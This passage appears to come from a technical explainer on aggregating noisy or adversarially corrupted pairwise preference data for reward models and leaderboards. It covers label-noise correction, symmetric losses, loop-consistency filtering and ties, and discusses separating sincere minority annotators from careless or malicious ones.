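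The correction amounts to replacing each recorded win fraction p′ with (p′ − ε)/(1 − 2ε). With ε = 0.1, a 58% majority becomes 60%, but the 95% who prefer x to z in profile A become an impossible 106%. If the developer compared only x and z, no finite scores would minimise the corrected loss. A 10% error rate can't be right for a pair on which 95% of a large group agree. The correction also leaves the Borda ranking unchanged, because it treats all comparisons alike. It restores the size of the leads, which matters in training, but it can't correct a ranking distorted by a biased group of annotators.

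A single error rate for all prompts is also hard to defend. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference (2026)* points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts, and describes learning from such uneven noise as an open problem.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences (2025)* builds on a way to avoid estimating ε. A loss is symmetric if ℓ(t) + ℓ(−t) is a constant C, where t is the lead of the preferred response. With swapped labels, the expected loss is

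$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(t)+\varepsilon\,\ell(-t)=(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(t)+\varepsilon C,$$

so the same scores are best for any ε below one half. The logistic loss isn't symmetric, but the smooth approximation to Kemeny is, because σ(t) + σ(−t) = 1. As described earlier, that loss hardly reacts to an answer that strongly contradicts the scores. At a fitted probability of 1%, the pull is 0.01, compared with 0.99 under the logistic loss, so upsets like the two on Chatbot Arena would count for almost nothing. In exchange, training may stop at a ranking that isn't the best.

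#### Filtering inconsistent pairs

In *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions*, Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) consider an attacker who can rewrite the entire result for some pairs but leaves the others alone. They prove that, with unlimited data on each pair, one can recover the true scores if and only if, for every split of the alternatives into two groups, most of the compared pairs with one alternative in each group are uncorrupted.

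When the developer chooses the pairs at random, the limit is about a quarter of each alternative's pairs. It is a quarter rather than a half because an attacker can divide the alternatives into two equal groups. About half of each alternative's pairs then have one member in each group, and corrupting slightly more than half of those is enough.

Their filter uses the earlier condition that, under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds around a loop of comparisons multiply to 1. If the product is far from 1, at least one result in the loop is corrupt. The filter looks for a small set of pairs that accounts for all the inconsistent loops, removes those pairs, and fits scores to the rest. It tolerates a constant share of corrupt pairs when most alternatives have many opponents, but only a shrinking share when comparisons are sparse.

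#### Allowing ties

Goibert and colleagues start from the Kemeny ranking and merge neighbouring alternatives into a tie when every win fraction within the merged group is close to one half. In profile A, a tolerance of 0.1 ties x and y above z. After the six-ballot attack, the method returns x above a tie between y and z, so y no longer falls from first place to last. In their experiments with four alternatives, ties made the result much harder to damage with little loss of accuracy when the original ranking contained near-ties. Part of the gain comes from ordering fewer pairs, because their main measure doesn't count an attack that only breaks a tie. At the widest tolerance all alternatives tie, so attacks can't damage the result, but it no longer ranks anything.

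### When the outlier is sincere

According to Bassett and Persky, robustness in voting means insensitivity to departures from majority opinion. This is a reasonable aim if annotators who disagree with the majority are careless, but they may want something different. The hypothetical college-admissions assistant served poorer students badly because they were a minority among its users, and a method that discounted outlying annotators would serve them worse.

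In profile A, the majority ranking is y, x, z. The five people who rank z, y, x disagree with it on two of the three pairs, and so do the 42 who rank x, z, y. A developer who removed everyone who disagreed with the majority on most pairs would discard 47 of the 100 annotators. The remaining 53 would agree perfectly, so the data would look clean. The loop test of Agarwal and colleagues has the same problem. The odds around the loop multiply to 0.04 instead of 1, so the test would flag the data as corrupted even if everyone had answered honestly.

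These methods assume that disagreement is error, so developers need other data to distinguish the two. The most direct approach is to ask the same people the same question again after they have had time to forget their answer. If the 58–42 split between y and x came from everyone answering at random with those odds, only 51% would repeat their first answer, whereas nearly everyone would if it came from settled tastes. Someone who errs independently at rate e contradicts themselves with probability 2e(1 − e), so an 18% rate of contradictions suggests a 10% error rate.

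Questions with a known answer, such as which of two replies is in the requested language, identify annotators who aren't reading, whatever their tastes. It also helps to have several annotators judge the same items and to record who made each judgment. Dissenters who share a value will agree with one another on new items, unlike those who clicked at random. Annotators' written reasons can show whether a surprising choice came from misreading the item or from their priorities.

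None of this distinguishes a sincere minority from a group of competent saboteurs, who would also be consistent and attentive and agree with each other. Agarwal and colleagues give an example in which an attacker raises a chosen group of alternatives against all the others and leaves no inconsistent loop. To detect this kind of attack, a platform needs evidence other than the preferences, such as who controls the accounts and whether they have an interest in the result.

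If the checks suggest that a group is sincere, removing it is a decision about whose preferences count, and the developer should defend it as one. Publishing the ranking with and without the group would at least show how much the ranking depends on that decision. A leaderboard can also protect large minorities directly, for instance by requiring local stability.
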